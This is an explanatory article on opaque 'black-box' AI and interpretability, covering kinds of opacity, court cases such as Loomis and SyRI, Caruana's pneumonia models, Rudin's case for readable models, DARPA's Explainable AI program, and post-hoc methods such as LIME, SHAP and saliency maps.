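# Black-box AI: the hazard of models that cannot be explained

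## What makes an AI system a black box, and what harm that does

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings are secret or too complex to follow. Much of AI fits this description, including lenders' software that turns a payment history into a score and chatbots that answer a question with an essay. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which a program fits a mathematical model to past examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The systems are opaque, meaning that the people who need to evaluate them cannot inspect or understand how they get from input to output. Those people may include judges, loan applicants and sometimes the engineers who built the system.

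Opacity does harm mainly by making a system's mistakes harder to notice and correct. A secret formula that was always right would do little harm, but real systems go wrong, for example when someone mistypes a record or when the past examples come from a different population than the one now being assessed. A doctor who cannot see why a model rates a patient as low risk cannot tell whether the reason is a good one. A teacher who loses a job over a score cannot prove the score wrong without seeing the calculation. The teacher lacks contestability, the ability of an affected person to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed. The harm grows with scale, since one formula may score a whole city and repeat the same mistake on thousands of people.

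### Secrecy, illiteracy and complexity

Jenna Burrell, a researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, sorted opacity into three forms in her 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*. One is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. American credit scores are a good example because the underlying method is simple. Lipton pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that the credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, which gives each input a weight and adds up the results, and cites interpretability as a reason for this choice. An outsider with the weights could work out a score on paper, but FICO keeps the exact formula secret.

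Burrell's next form is technical illiteracy. Reading code is a specialist skill, so a benefits agency could publish every line of its eligibility software and most claimants would still not understand it. The last form is complexity inherent in machine learning, which specialists cannot follow either. Burrell's examples were a neural network (a model made of many layers of simple calculations) that recognises handwritten digits, and a spam filter. A person recognises a scam email by its story, such as a stranger with a fortune asking for help. The filter adds up weights on separate words, and those weights do not correspond to any reason a person would give.

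Each form of opacity needs a different remedy. A court order can end secrecy, and an expert witness can make up for a defendant's lack of training. Neither makes a network with billions of weights much easier to understand. The options there are to build a simpler model or find a way to explain the complicated one.

In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the law professor Frank Pasquale focused on secrecy as a source of power. Firms that rate people's credit, rank search results and trade in finance collect ever more detail about individuals, while trade-secret law and confidentiality agreements hide the firms' methods from them. This secrecy benefits the firms, because a firm that nobody can examine need not answer for its mistakes. Some of the complexity that outsiders encounter is also deliberate, he argued, because a firm that must disclose something may bury it in so much material that nobody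 can use it, a practice he called obfuscation.

Firms and governments argue that disclosing a formula lets people game it. Lipton noted that borrowers can raise their credit scores by requesting higher credit limits without changing their spending, which improves their debt ratio but not their ability to repay. But the argument is weaker when the inputs are harder to manipulate. Nobody can game a past conviction, for example. FICO itself has also suggested ways for people to raise their scores.

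### Readable models and explanations after the fact

Computer scientists have mostly worked on complexity, and they use the word "interpretable" for two different things. An interpretable model is one whose structure a person can read without a separate explanation. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. Lipton distinguished the two as "transparency" and "post-hoc interpretability", then showed that transparency itself covers several properties, and that a model can have some of them without the others.

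Simulatability, the strictest form of transparency, requires that a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the prediction. Decomposability requires only that each input, parameter and calculation make intuitive sense on its own, as when one branch of a decision tree reads "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure rather than the finished model. For a linear model, which is a weighted sum of its inputs, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution. When Lipton wrote, deep neural networks had no comparable guarantee.

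Linear models and decision trees are not always easier to understand than neural networks, though many people believe they are. A linear model with thousands of inputs or a very deep decision tree is too large for a person to work through, so it fails simulatability, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow. The weights in even a short linear model can be misleading. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. A reader who saw only a positive weight might conclude that vaccines cause flu. A claim that a model is interpretable therefore means little unless it specifies in what sense and to whom.

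Post-hoc explanations appeal to developers because they can keep their most accurate model and explain it afterwards. But these explanations may not be faithful, meaning they may not match what the model actually computed. Lipton described a system in which one model plays a game and a second model explains the strategy in words. The developers trained the second model to reproduce what human players had said about their own play, so its explanations could sound right and still have little to do with how the first model picked its moves. People also give misleading explanations. Lipton cited reporting on university admissions in which praise for "leadership" hid racial or gender discrimination.

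Lipton did not conclude that developers should always prefer readable models. Giving up predictive power has drawbacks too, especially in medicine, and he suspected that some demands for transparency came from institutional prejudice against new methods. He also discussed European rules that promise an explanation of automated decisions, now part of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. His argument here is more useful to the people affected by such decisions: an explanation helps them only if it contains claims they could show to be false, and if there is some way to change the decision when they do. He found little published work on interpretability that addressed contestability.

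### When an explanation is needed

Some opaque systems don't need to be explained. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. According to the paper, explanations are unnecessary when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when engineers have studied the problem so thoroughly, and tested the system so much in real use, that people trust it despite its flaws.

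"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues that explanation becomes necessary when people cannot specify everything they want from a system in a form that a computer can optimise or a tester can check. The paper distinguishes this incompleteness from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, but no one can quantify a kind of discrimination that the designers of a loan model never thought of. Sometimes the goal itself is incomplete, as when a clinical system aims to lower cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep up the treatment. An explanation is one way to reveal such a gap. The standard example is a hospital model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk.

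The criterion is good, but it leaves open who decides when a problem has been studied well enough. A vendor has a strong incentive to say that its own product meets the criterion.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also complained that researchers judged interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it", and they proposed three levels of evaluation to replace it. Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users doing their real work, for example by measuring whether doctors who see it catch more errors in diagnosis. It gives the strongest evidence and costs the most. Human-grounded evaluation uses ordinary volunteers and a simpler task. The experimenter might show them an input and an explanation and ask them to predict the model's output, or to say what would have to change to produce a different output. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and instead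 measures a stand-in for interpretability, such as sparsity, which is how few inputs a model uses. It is cheap, but it makes sense only once experiments with people have shown that the stand-in tracks understanding.

Their paper also separates global explanations, which describe a model's general patterns, from local ones, which give the reasons for a single decision. An auditor looking for bias across a bank's customers needs a global explanation, but that may not help a rejected applicant, who needs a local one.

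### Opacity in the record of AI failures

It is hard to establish how often opacity plays a part in real failures. The obvious source is the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI. It held 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Some of these incidents are labelled using the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) scheme, which *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) introduced. The labels cover the system's purpose, such as face recognition, how its developers built it, and the technical fault that led to the harm. One such fault is concept drift, in which the world changes after training and the learned patterns stop holding.

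Annotators work from public reports, mainly in the press, which nearly always reveal the system's goal, sometimes its method and rarely the fault. They therefore start from the goal, look up earlier incidents with the same goal, infer the likely method from those incidents and their own expertise, and then infer the fault in the same way. They mark a label "known" if they are almost certain of it and "potential" if they think it probable. In the first 41 incidents, they marked slightly more than half of the labels as potential. Earlier labels guide later ones, so a wrong guess can spread to later incidents. Even a "known" fault reflects the confidence of outsiders who have not examined the system itself.

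The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page counts 42 incidents in which "lack of transparency" is a known technical failure, behind generalisation failure (68) and unsafe exposure or access (47). *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports 188 incidents with GMF labels, so if that total has not changed much, "lack of transparency" applies to slightly more than a fifth of them. The page does not define "lack of explainability" or give a count for it. It shows only the five most common labels, and the fifth has 36 incidents, so "lack of explainability" can be a known failure in at most 36.

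The page does not define "lack of transparency" either. In ordinary usage, a system lacks transparency when somebody could disclose how it works but does not, and it lacks explainability when even a person with full access cannot say why it produced a given output. Lack of transparency is close to Burrell's secrecy, and lack of explainability is close to her complexity. Classifying lack of transparency as a technical failure is a little odd, since keeping a formula confidential is a business decision.

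The GMF scheme treats lack of transparency as contributing to the failure, and whether that is right depends on which failure one means. Paeth and colleagues define causation in the usual counterfactual way, so that a system's behaviour causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. By the same test, opacity did not cause the wrong score in the earlier school example, because the software would have produced that score even if the school had published its formula. The teacher might well have kept the job, though, because somebody could have found the mistake in time. Opacity therefore hides the cause of the wrong output and becomes a cause of the lasting harm. The clear exception is where the law entitles a person to reasons, because withholding them is then a wrong in itself, even if the score was right.

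A black-box system can still be tested for accuracy. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 40* concerns the accuracy of COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Researchers at Dartmouth College gave 462 untrained people short descriptions of defendants, with seven facts highlighted, and asked them to rate the risk. Their pooled judgment was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. To test the software, the researchers needed only its predictions and a record of who had reoffended, not its formula. But such a test cannot show a defendant whether his own score is among the 35% that are wrong.

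The database probably understates the problem because it can include only failures that somebody noticed, and opacity makes failures harder to notice.

### Three court cases

COMPAS was also central to *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed that he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to compare him with a reference group and score three kinds of risk from one to ten. It rated Loomis high-risk on all three. The report containing the scores included a warning that they should not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The trial judge nonetheless mentioned them when he ruled out probation, and imposed consecutive sentences totalling six years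 of confinement and five of supervision.

The developer of COMPAS withheld its formula as a trade secret. He also said that he had not designed the software for sentencing, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). A defence expert testified that the court did not even know whether the reference group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

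All seven justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. They held that judges may consider a COMPAS score if they observe certain cautions and do not let it determine the sentence. The trial judge had other reasons for his sentence and said he would have imposed the same one without the score. The justices added that Loomis could check the answers and criminal history used to produce the score. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reported two of their concerns: that the tool's risk factors might correlate with race, and that Wisconsin had not tested it on its own population. In June 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

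The ruling's case for allowing a score calculated by a secret formula is not very convincing. The judge didn't need the score unless it made a difference, and if it did, Loomis had no way to test how his answers were turned into a number. The court also observed that sentencing has several purposes, only some of which concern reoffending. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought explanation was necessary when goals are incompletely specified in this way. In Burrell's terms, the main obstacle was secrecy. Illiteracy also played some part, since the expert complained that the bar charts misinformed judges, and publishing the formula would not have fixed that.

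From the 2011–12 school year to 2015–16, the Houston school district used a product from the software company SAS to calculate value-added scores, which estimate a teacher's effect on pupils' test results. The scores made up a significant part of each teacher's evaluation, and the district could dismiss teachers because of them. Courthouse News reported that the district had announced a goal of firing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets, so, according to Education Week (2017), neither the teachers nor the district could see how the scores were produced or verify them.

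In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that scoring them with SAS's secret algorithm denied them due process. The district had acknowledged that it could not promptly correct a single wrong score, because each teacher's result affected the others and any correction meant rerunning the whole analysis. Smith did not think SAS had to disclose its algorithm. He thought that if a public body's secret algorithm could not meet the minimum of due process, the remedy was to strike down the policy of using it.

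That ruling allowed the claim to go to trial, but the parties settled later in 2017 without one. The American Federation of Teachers, which had an interest in describing the outcome this way, said the settlement ended value-added dismissals in practice because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The opacity again came from secrecy. The result most likely differed because a Houston score could count heavily towards ending a teacher's career, whereas the Wisconsin justices had satisfied themselves that Loomis's score had not determined his sentence.

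The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) linked records from tax, benefits and other public agencies and flagged people whose data suggested fraud. The authorities used it in particular neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones. Civil-rights groups and a trade union sued. The state would not disclose the risk model, indicators or thresholds, arguing that fraudsters would adapt to them, and the law did not require it to tell people that the system had flagged them. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the intrusion unjustified because the system was too opaque and too hard to verify.

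This was the kind of secrecy Burrell describes, practised here by the state, and it left unclear whether the system was also too complex to understand. The claimants suspected that SyRI used deep learning, the technique behind large neural networks. The state denied it, and the judges could not tell who was right because they had not seen the risk model either.

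## Models built to be readable: the pneumonia case and Rudin's argument

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. Rich Caruana, then a graduate student, helped train the models. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recalled in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate. The usual measure of accuracy is AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one set of patients, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. The team still chose logistic regression for real patients.

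Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) describes how the problem was discovered. Caruana's colleague Ambrosino was training a different kind of model, made of if-then rules, on the pneumonia data. One night he noticed a rule that patients with a history of asthma were low-risk and should not be hospitalized. He showed it to Caruana, who said that you didn't need to be a doctor to find it odd.

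Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. But the records showed who had died after treatment, and the researchers needed to predict who would be in danger without it.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the fault. The asthmatics in the test data had also received intensive care, so a model that rated them as low-risk predicted their outcomes correctly. The model would have started to fail only when a hospital acted on its predictions and sent asthmatics home.

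The team knew several ways to repair the neural network's handling of asthma, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients. They rejected the network because they could not tell what else needed repair. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home too. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but a person could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

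### Adding up curves

Caruana later returned to the pneumonia data with generalized additive models (GAMs), which are more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. A GAM adds up one separate curve for each input:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g converts that probability into log odds, ln(p/(1−p)), a scale on which the inputs' contributions add up. β₀ is a baseline, and fⱼ is the curve for input xⱼ, such as age. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

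Some effects depend on two inputs at once. Among the pneumonia patients without cancer, risk rose with age, but among those with cancer it was highest in the youngest. Two separate curves cannot express this, so an extended version called GA2M adds terms for pairs of inputs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A person can read each pair of features as a heat map. The training procedure builds the single-feature curves first, then ranks all possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain and keeps the best few (10 of 1,035 for pneumonia).

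The pneumonia data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, with 46 inputs for each. Caruana and colleagues trained their models on 9,847 of these patients and tested the models on the other 4,352. They also tried to predict which of about 297,000 patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving, using 3,956 inputs. They compared their models with random forests and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read.

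| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The readable models did at least as well as the opaque ones on pneumonia, and GA2M did about as well as boosted trees on readmission. The comparison does not include a neural network, but in the 1990s neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, which would put them roughly level with GA2M.

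An invented example shows how someone might repair such a model. Suppose a hospital admits pneumonia patients whose predicted risk of death is above 15%. Its GAM has a baseline of −2.2 and a temperature curve that rises to +0.8 at 40°C, then drops to −0.4 for higher fevers. For a man of 70 with a temperature of 40.5°C, the model adds +0.3 for age and −0.4 for temperature to the baseline, which gives a score of −2.3. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts this to a risk of 9%, so the hospital sends him home. A doctor who looks at the plot finds the drop implausible and remembers that her colleagues rush anyone above 40°C to intensive care. She redraws the curve to stay at +0.8 above 40°C. The man's score rises to −1.1 and his risk to 25%, so the hospital admits him.

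The plot could not show why the curve dropped. Very high fevers might have been rare in the data, in which case the drop would be noise. A readable curve shows an association, and a person has to supply the causal knowledge. Correcting one curve does not always remove the problem either. If a model's inputs include inhaler prescriptions, it may still rate asthmatics as low-risk because of the inhaler curve, even after someone has fixed the asthma curve.

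The GA2M learned the asthma pattern too, along with others that the 1990s team had missed. Chest pain and chronic lung disease also appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that, as with asthma, patients with a history of either had received faster and more aggressive care. In the abstract of a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana wrote that the old neural network had probably learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease as well. Nobody knew at the time because the rule-based model had no rules about them. If he is right, the team would have corrected the asthma pattern and put a network with other dangerous faults into use.

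Other curves revealed quirks in the data. Risk jumped at age 67, perhaps because people had retired and their insurance had changed. It fell after 100, probably because there were so few patients that old. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 because the dataset had no values in that range. Hospital staff had apparently entered every heart rate between those limits as "normal".

The readmission model is harder to call readable. It has more than 4,000 terms, so it fails Lipton's test of simulatability, and nobody would study every plot. Caruana and colleagues instead sorted the terms by how much each raised a particular patient's risk. One patient with a predicted 93% chance of returning had been an inpatient 19 times in the previous year. Sorting the terms gives a useful explanation of one prediction, and a faithful one because the terms are the model's own, but people could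 miss a dangerous curve far down the list.

### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models. She argued that post-hoc explanations cannot be fully faithful to the models they describe, and that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

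Rudin argues that if an explanation matched everything the black box computed, it would be equivalent to the black box, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model for 90% of people is wrong for the other 10%, who cannot tell that they are in that group. Even an explanation that matches all of the model's outputs may be unfaithful, because it may calculate them differently. Rudin thought this had happened when the news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, the software courts use to predict reoffending, with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that used only those two could have produced similar scores.

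This argument shows that no simple explanation can replace a complicated model, but an incomplete explanation can still be useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximations can improve users' working understanding of a black box and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. How far real explanation methods fall short is an empirical question. But a defendant who wants to contest a score needs the actual reason for it, not an approximation that is usually right.

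The claim about accuracy applies mainly to structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age or number of arrests. Rudin offered a list of rules for predicting arrest within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

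An algorithm called CORELS found the list by minimising the following quantity:

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

The constant λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to eliminate most of them without checking them. It solved the Broward problem in under a minute.

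The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence for Rudin's argument than it looks. By her own account, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. An interpretable model that matches COMPAS shows that secrecy does not improve accuracy, which matters for cases like Loomis's, but it does not show whether complexity does. Untrained volunteers also matched COMPAS's accuracy, which further weakens the comparison.

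A 2018 FICO competition is a better test. FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an additive model instead, found no difference in performance between readable and opaque models on the data, and won a prize. In earlier work on New York's electrical grid, she found that algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team improved their predictions by much more because they could read the results and correct the data.

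Rudin also gave a theoretical reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. Because data are finite, many different models may fit them about equally well. She called the models whose accuracy is close to the best available the Rashomon set, and argued that if this set is large enough, it probably includes a simple model. This is plausible, and it would explain why different algorithms so often reach similar accuracy. But she presented this as a theory, and even if a simple model exists, it may be very hard to find.

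Complicated models also make clerical mistakes more likely. If each of the 130 factors in a COMPAS survey has a 1% chance of being entered wrongly, about 73% of surveys will contain at least one error. Loomis could check his answers, but he could not tell which mistakes would matter. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, according to Rudin, and a judge who could read the formula would know to consider it separately.

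Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. This rule is more modest than the title of her paper. A weaker alternative would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Neither rule would require a hospital to give up accuracy. The weaker one seems hard to object to, since it only requires a vendor to look for a readable model before claiming that none is good enough.

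### DARPA's bet on explanation

DARPA, the US military's research agency, started from the opposite assumption. Its Explainable AI program, which ran from 2017 to 2021, aimed to help people such as intelligence analysts and drone operators understand the systems they worked with. A chart in its call for proposals ranked deep learning highest for performance and lowest for explainability, and decision trees the reverse. Rudin objected that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. The chart also implied a single fixed dataset, whereas in practice analysts clean up their data after reading the results. Gunning and Aha called the chart "notional" in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), though they did think performance and explainability were inherently in tension.

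DARPA funded eleven teams to build explainable systems and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. Its three strategies were to build readable models, to modify deep networks so that they learned more explainable features, and to infer an approximate model from a black box's behaviour. Rudin criticised the last of these most.

The program tested explanations on people much more than earlier research had. In a 2021 presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, the program's manager, Turek, reported user studies with about 12,700 participants. People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong. The effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse.

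*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study that paired volunteers with an AI helper in a version of the video game *StarCraft II*. The players had a strong incentive to learn the helper's strengths and weaknesses, but the paper reports that their ideas about how it worked were "impressively wrong". Their understanding and their performance with the helper improved after they saw explanations, and the researchers found no significant improvement without explanations.

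These results suggest that post-hoc explanations can be useful, but they don't show that the explanations are faithful to the model, because people may like a misleading explanation as much as a true one. The program also produced some evidence against its own chart. Turek described a technique from the University of California, Berkeley, that used explanation methods to check whether an image classifier was relying on the right evidence. The technique raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds, and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

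### Medicine's tolerance of black boxes

In 2019, Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, responded to the demand for interpretability by pointing out that medicine already relies on treatments nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium affects mood is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed it was false. London concluded that hospitals should judge AI by careful testing on the exact task it will perform, and that preferring a less accurate model because it is simpler can lead to deaths.

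He also disputed the lesson of the pneumonia case, arguing that the model correctly predicted which patients would die under standard care and that the mistake was using it to decide who needed care. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) similarly described the unrepaired model as good for health insurers but unfit for treatment decisions. They disagree about how a hospital would discover the mismatch. London's answer included trials in real clinics before deployment. Reading the model exposed the asthma problem without putting anyone at risk, whereas a trial might well have exposed it, but only after doctors had sent asthmatic patients home.

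Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept that explanations cannot replace trials, but argue that developers can use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial starts. They also find the comparison with drugs misleading, because hospitals let only trained specialists operate complex equipment such as radiography machines. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) includes another objection to this comparison, that a model's performance can drop sharply even at another hospital in the same city, whereas a drug's effects are more likely to carry over.

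London's strongest point applies only where the black box is more accurate. Rudin's rule would not forbid a black box there, so the two disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. With hospital records and credit files, a good readable model is often as accurate, which leaves little reason to accept a black box. London's point is stronger for scans and text, where readable models have been much harder to build.

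### Images and language

A GAM is readable because its inputs mean something on their own, but a single pixel doesn't, so a curve for each pixel would be useless. For images, Rudin's answer was the prototype network, which compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a bird, it might separately match the head and throat to those of a typical sparrow, then add up the weighted similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. The matches faithfully show how the network reached its answer because they are part of the computation. But the network also learns its own measure of similarity, so a person can see which two patches matched without knowing why they counted as alike.

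Readable language models are harder still to build, because a chatbot may have to write about anything. The company Guide Labs built one called Steerling-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe labelling over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text with more than 33,000 concepts that people can understand. They placed a concept layer between the main network and the step that chooses words. The score for each candidate word is an exact sum of contributions from that layer, much as a GAM's risk score is a sum of curves. An engineer can see which concepts favoured a word, and can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

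Madsen and colleagues measured how the concept layer affects performance by training models with and without it, using amounts of computation that spanned a factor of about a thousand. The layer reduced performance by a small amount that stayed the same as models grew. Larger models also predicted concepts more accurately and relied on them for more of their output. This is good evidence that larger models need not lose more performance to be interpretable, at least over the range tested, which stops far short of the largest commercial systems.

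Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, which were trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. Some of that gap presumably comes from the difference in training computation, so the comparison with and without the concept layer is a better measure of how interpretability affects performance.

The concept layer leaves much unexplained. No fixed list of concepts can cover everything in a text, so the model also uses unknown concepts, which have no human labels, and a residual for whatever neither set captures. Both can affect the choice of words. The network beneath the layer, which holds most of the parameters, is still an opaque transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots. An engineer can see that a medical concept made a word more likely, but not how the network computed that the concept applied.

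## Explaining a neural network after training

Few developers design neural networks that people can easily understand, so anyone who wants to understand one usually has to explain it after training. The most common tools are feature attributions, which assign each input, such as a word in an email, a pixel in a photograph or an entry on a loan form, a score for its contribution to an output.

### LIME and SHAP

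Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method called LIME, which explains one prediction at a time and needs no access to the model's workings. Suppose a classifier labels an email as spam. LIME makes many copies of the email with different words missing, runs them through the classifier and records how the spam probability changes. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies most like the original. The linear model's weight on each word is the explanation. In symbols, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

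L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, and L measures how badly g reproduces f's outputs on the altered copies. The term πₓ weights each copy by its closeness to the original input x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of words g uses.

Explaining a model after training can expose one that is right for bad reasons. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a model of 500 decision trees that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist ones with 92.4% accuracy. LIME showed that the model relied partly on words from the message headers, such as "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. The accuracy figure alone would not have revealed this. But LIME's linear model matches the black box only near one input, and someone has to decide what counts as near.

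SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players who cooperated. Suppose a lender's model predicts a 10% risk of default for the average applicant and 30% for an applicant with a low income and heavy debts. If she had average debts but the same income, her risk would be 18%. If she had an average income but the same debts, it would be 14%. Her income therefore adds 8 points if counted before her debts (10 to 18) and 16 if counted after them (14 to 30). SHAP averages the two and attributes 12 points to her income. The same calculation attributes 8 points to her debts, and the two shares add up to the 20-point difference between her risk and the average applicant's.

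With more inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the model's output given only the inputs in S. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so SHAP usually approximates the sum. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other records. This can produce impossible records, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

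Even an exact SHAP explanation does not show how a model's inputs interact. The applicant might read that her debts account for 8 points and expect to remove 8 by paying them down to the average. She would remove 12, because in this model debt adds more points when income is low. A model that simply added 12 points for her income and 8 for her debts would produce the same explanation.

Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can deliberately make LIME and SHAP present a biased model as harmless. An auditor should therefore not rely on either method alone when the model's owner has something to hide.

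### Saliency maps and the sanity checks

For images, researchers often use a saliency map, which colours each pixel by how much it matters to the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, ∂S/∂x, which measures how much the network's score S for a class such as "bird" would change if pixel x changed slightly. Gradient maps tend to be speckled, so researchers have devised variants that look cleaner. A map that neatly outlines the bird seems to show that the network based its score on the bird.

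*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of that conclusion. One replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back, until nothing the network learned is left. If the map depends on what the network learned, it should change substantially. The other test trains a new network on the same pictures with their labels shuffled. That network can only memorise the shuffled labels, so it does no better than guessing on new pictures. A map that looks the same for the original and new networks cannot be explaining the connection between pictures and labels.

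| Method | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity of the score to each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Sensitivity of the score to a late layer of the network | Passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | The gradient, dropping negative values at each step back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM combined with Guided Backpropagation | Failed |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | The gradient, or an average of gradients, multiplied by the picture | Mixed |

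The Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed as the researchers randomised the network's layers. Methods that multiply the gradient by the picture gave mixed results. The signs of their values changed almost at once, so pixels that had counted for "bird" might now count against it. But the bird's outline was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, because multiplying by the picture makes it show through regardless of what the network has learned.

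Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and has no connection to the network. Its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps. A convincing map is therefore not evidence of faithfulness, because the viewer can compare it only with the photograph, and an outline of the bird matches the photograph whether or not the network used it. Passing the tests shows only that a method's maps depend on the network, not that people will interpret them correctly.

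### Testing for a concept

Pixels are an awkward unit for an explanation because people don't think about images pixel by pixel. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed TCAV, a method that tests for concepts people use. Brian Christian presents it in *The Alignment Problem*. Unlike LIME, TCAV requires access to the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing an input.

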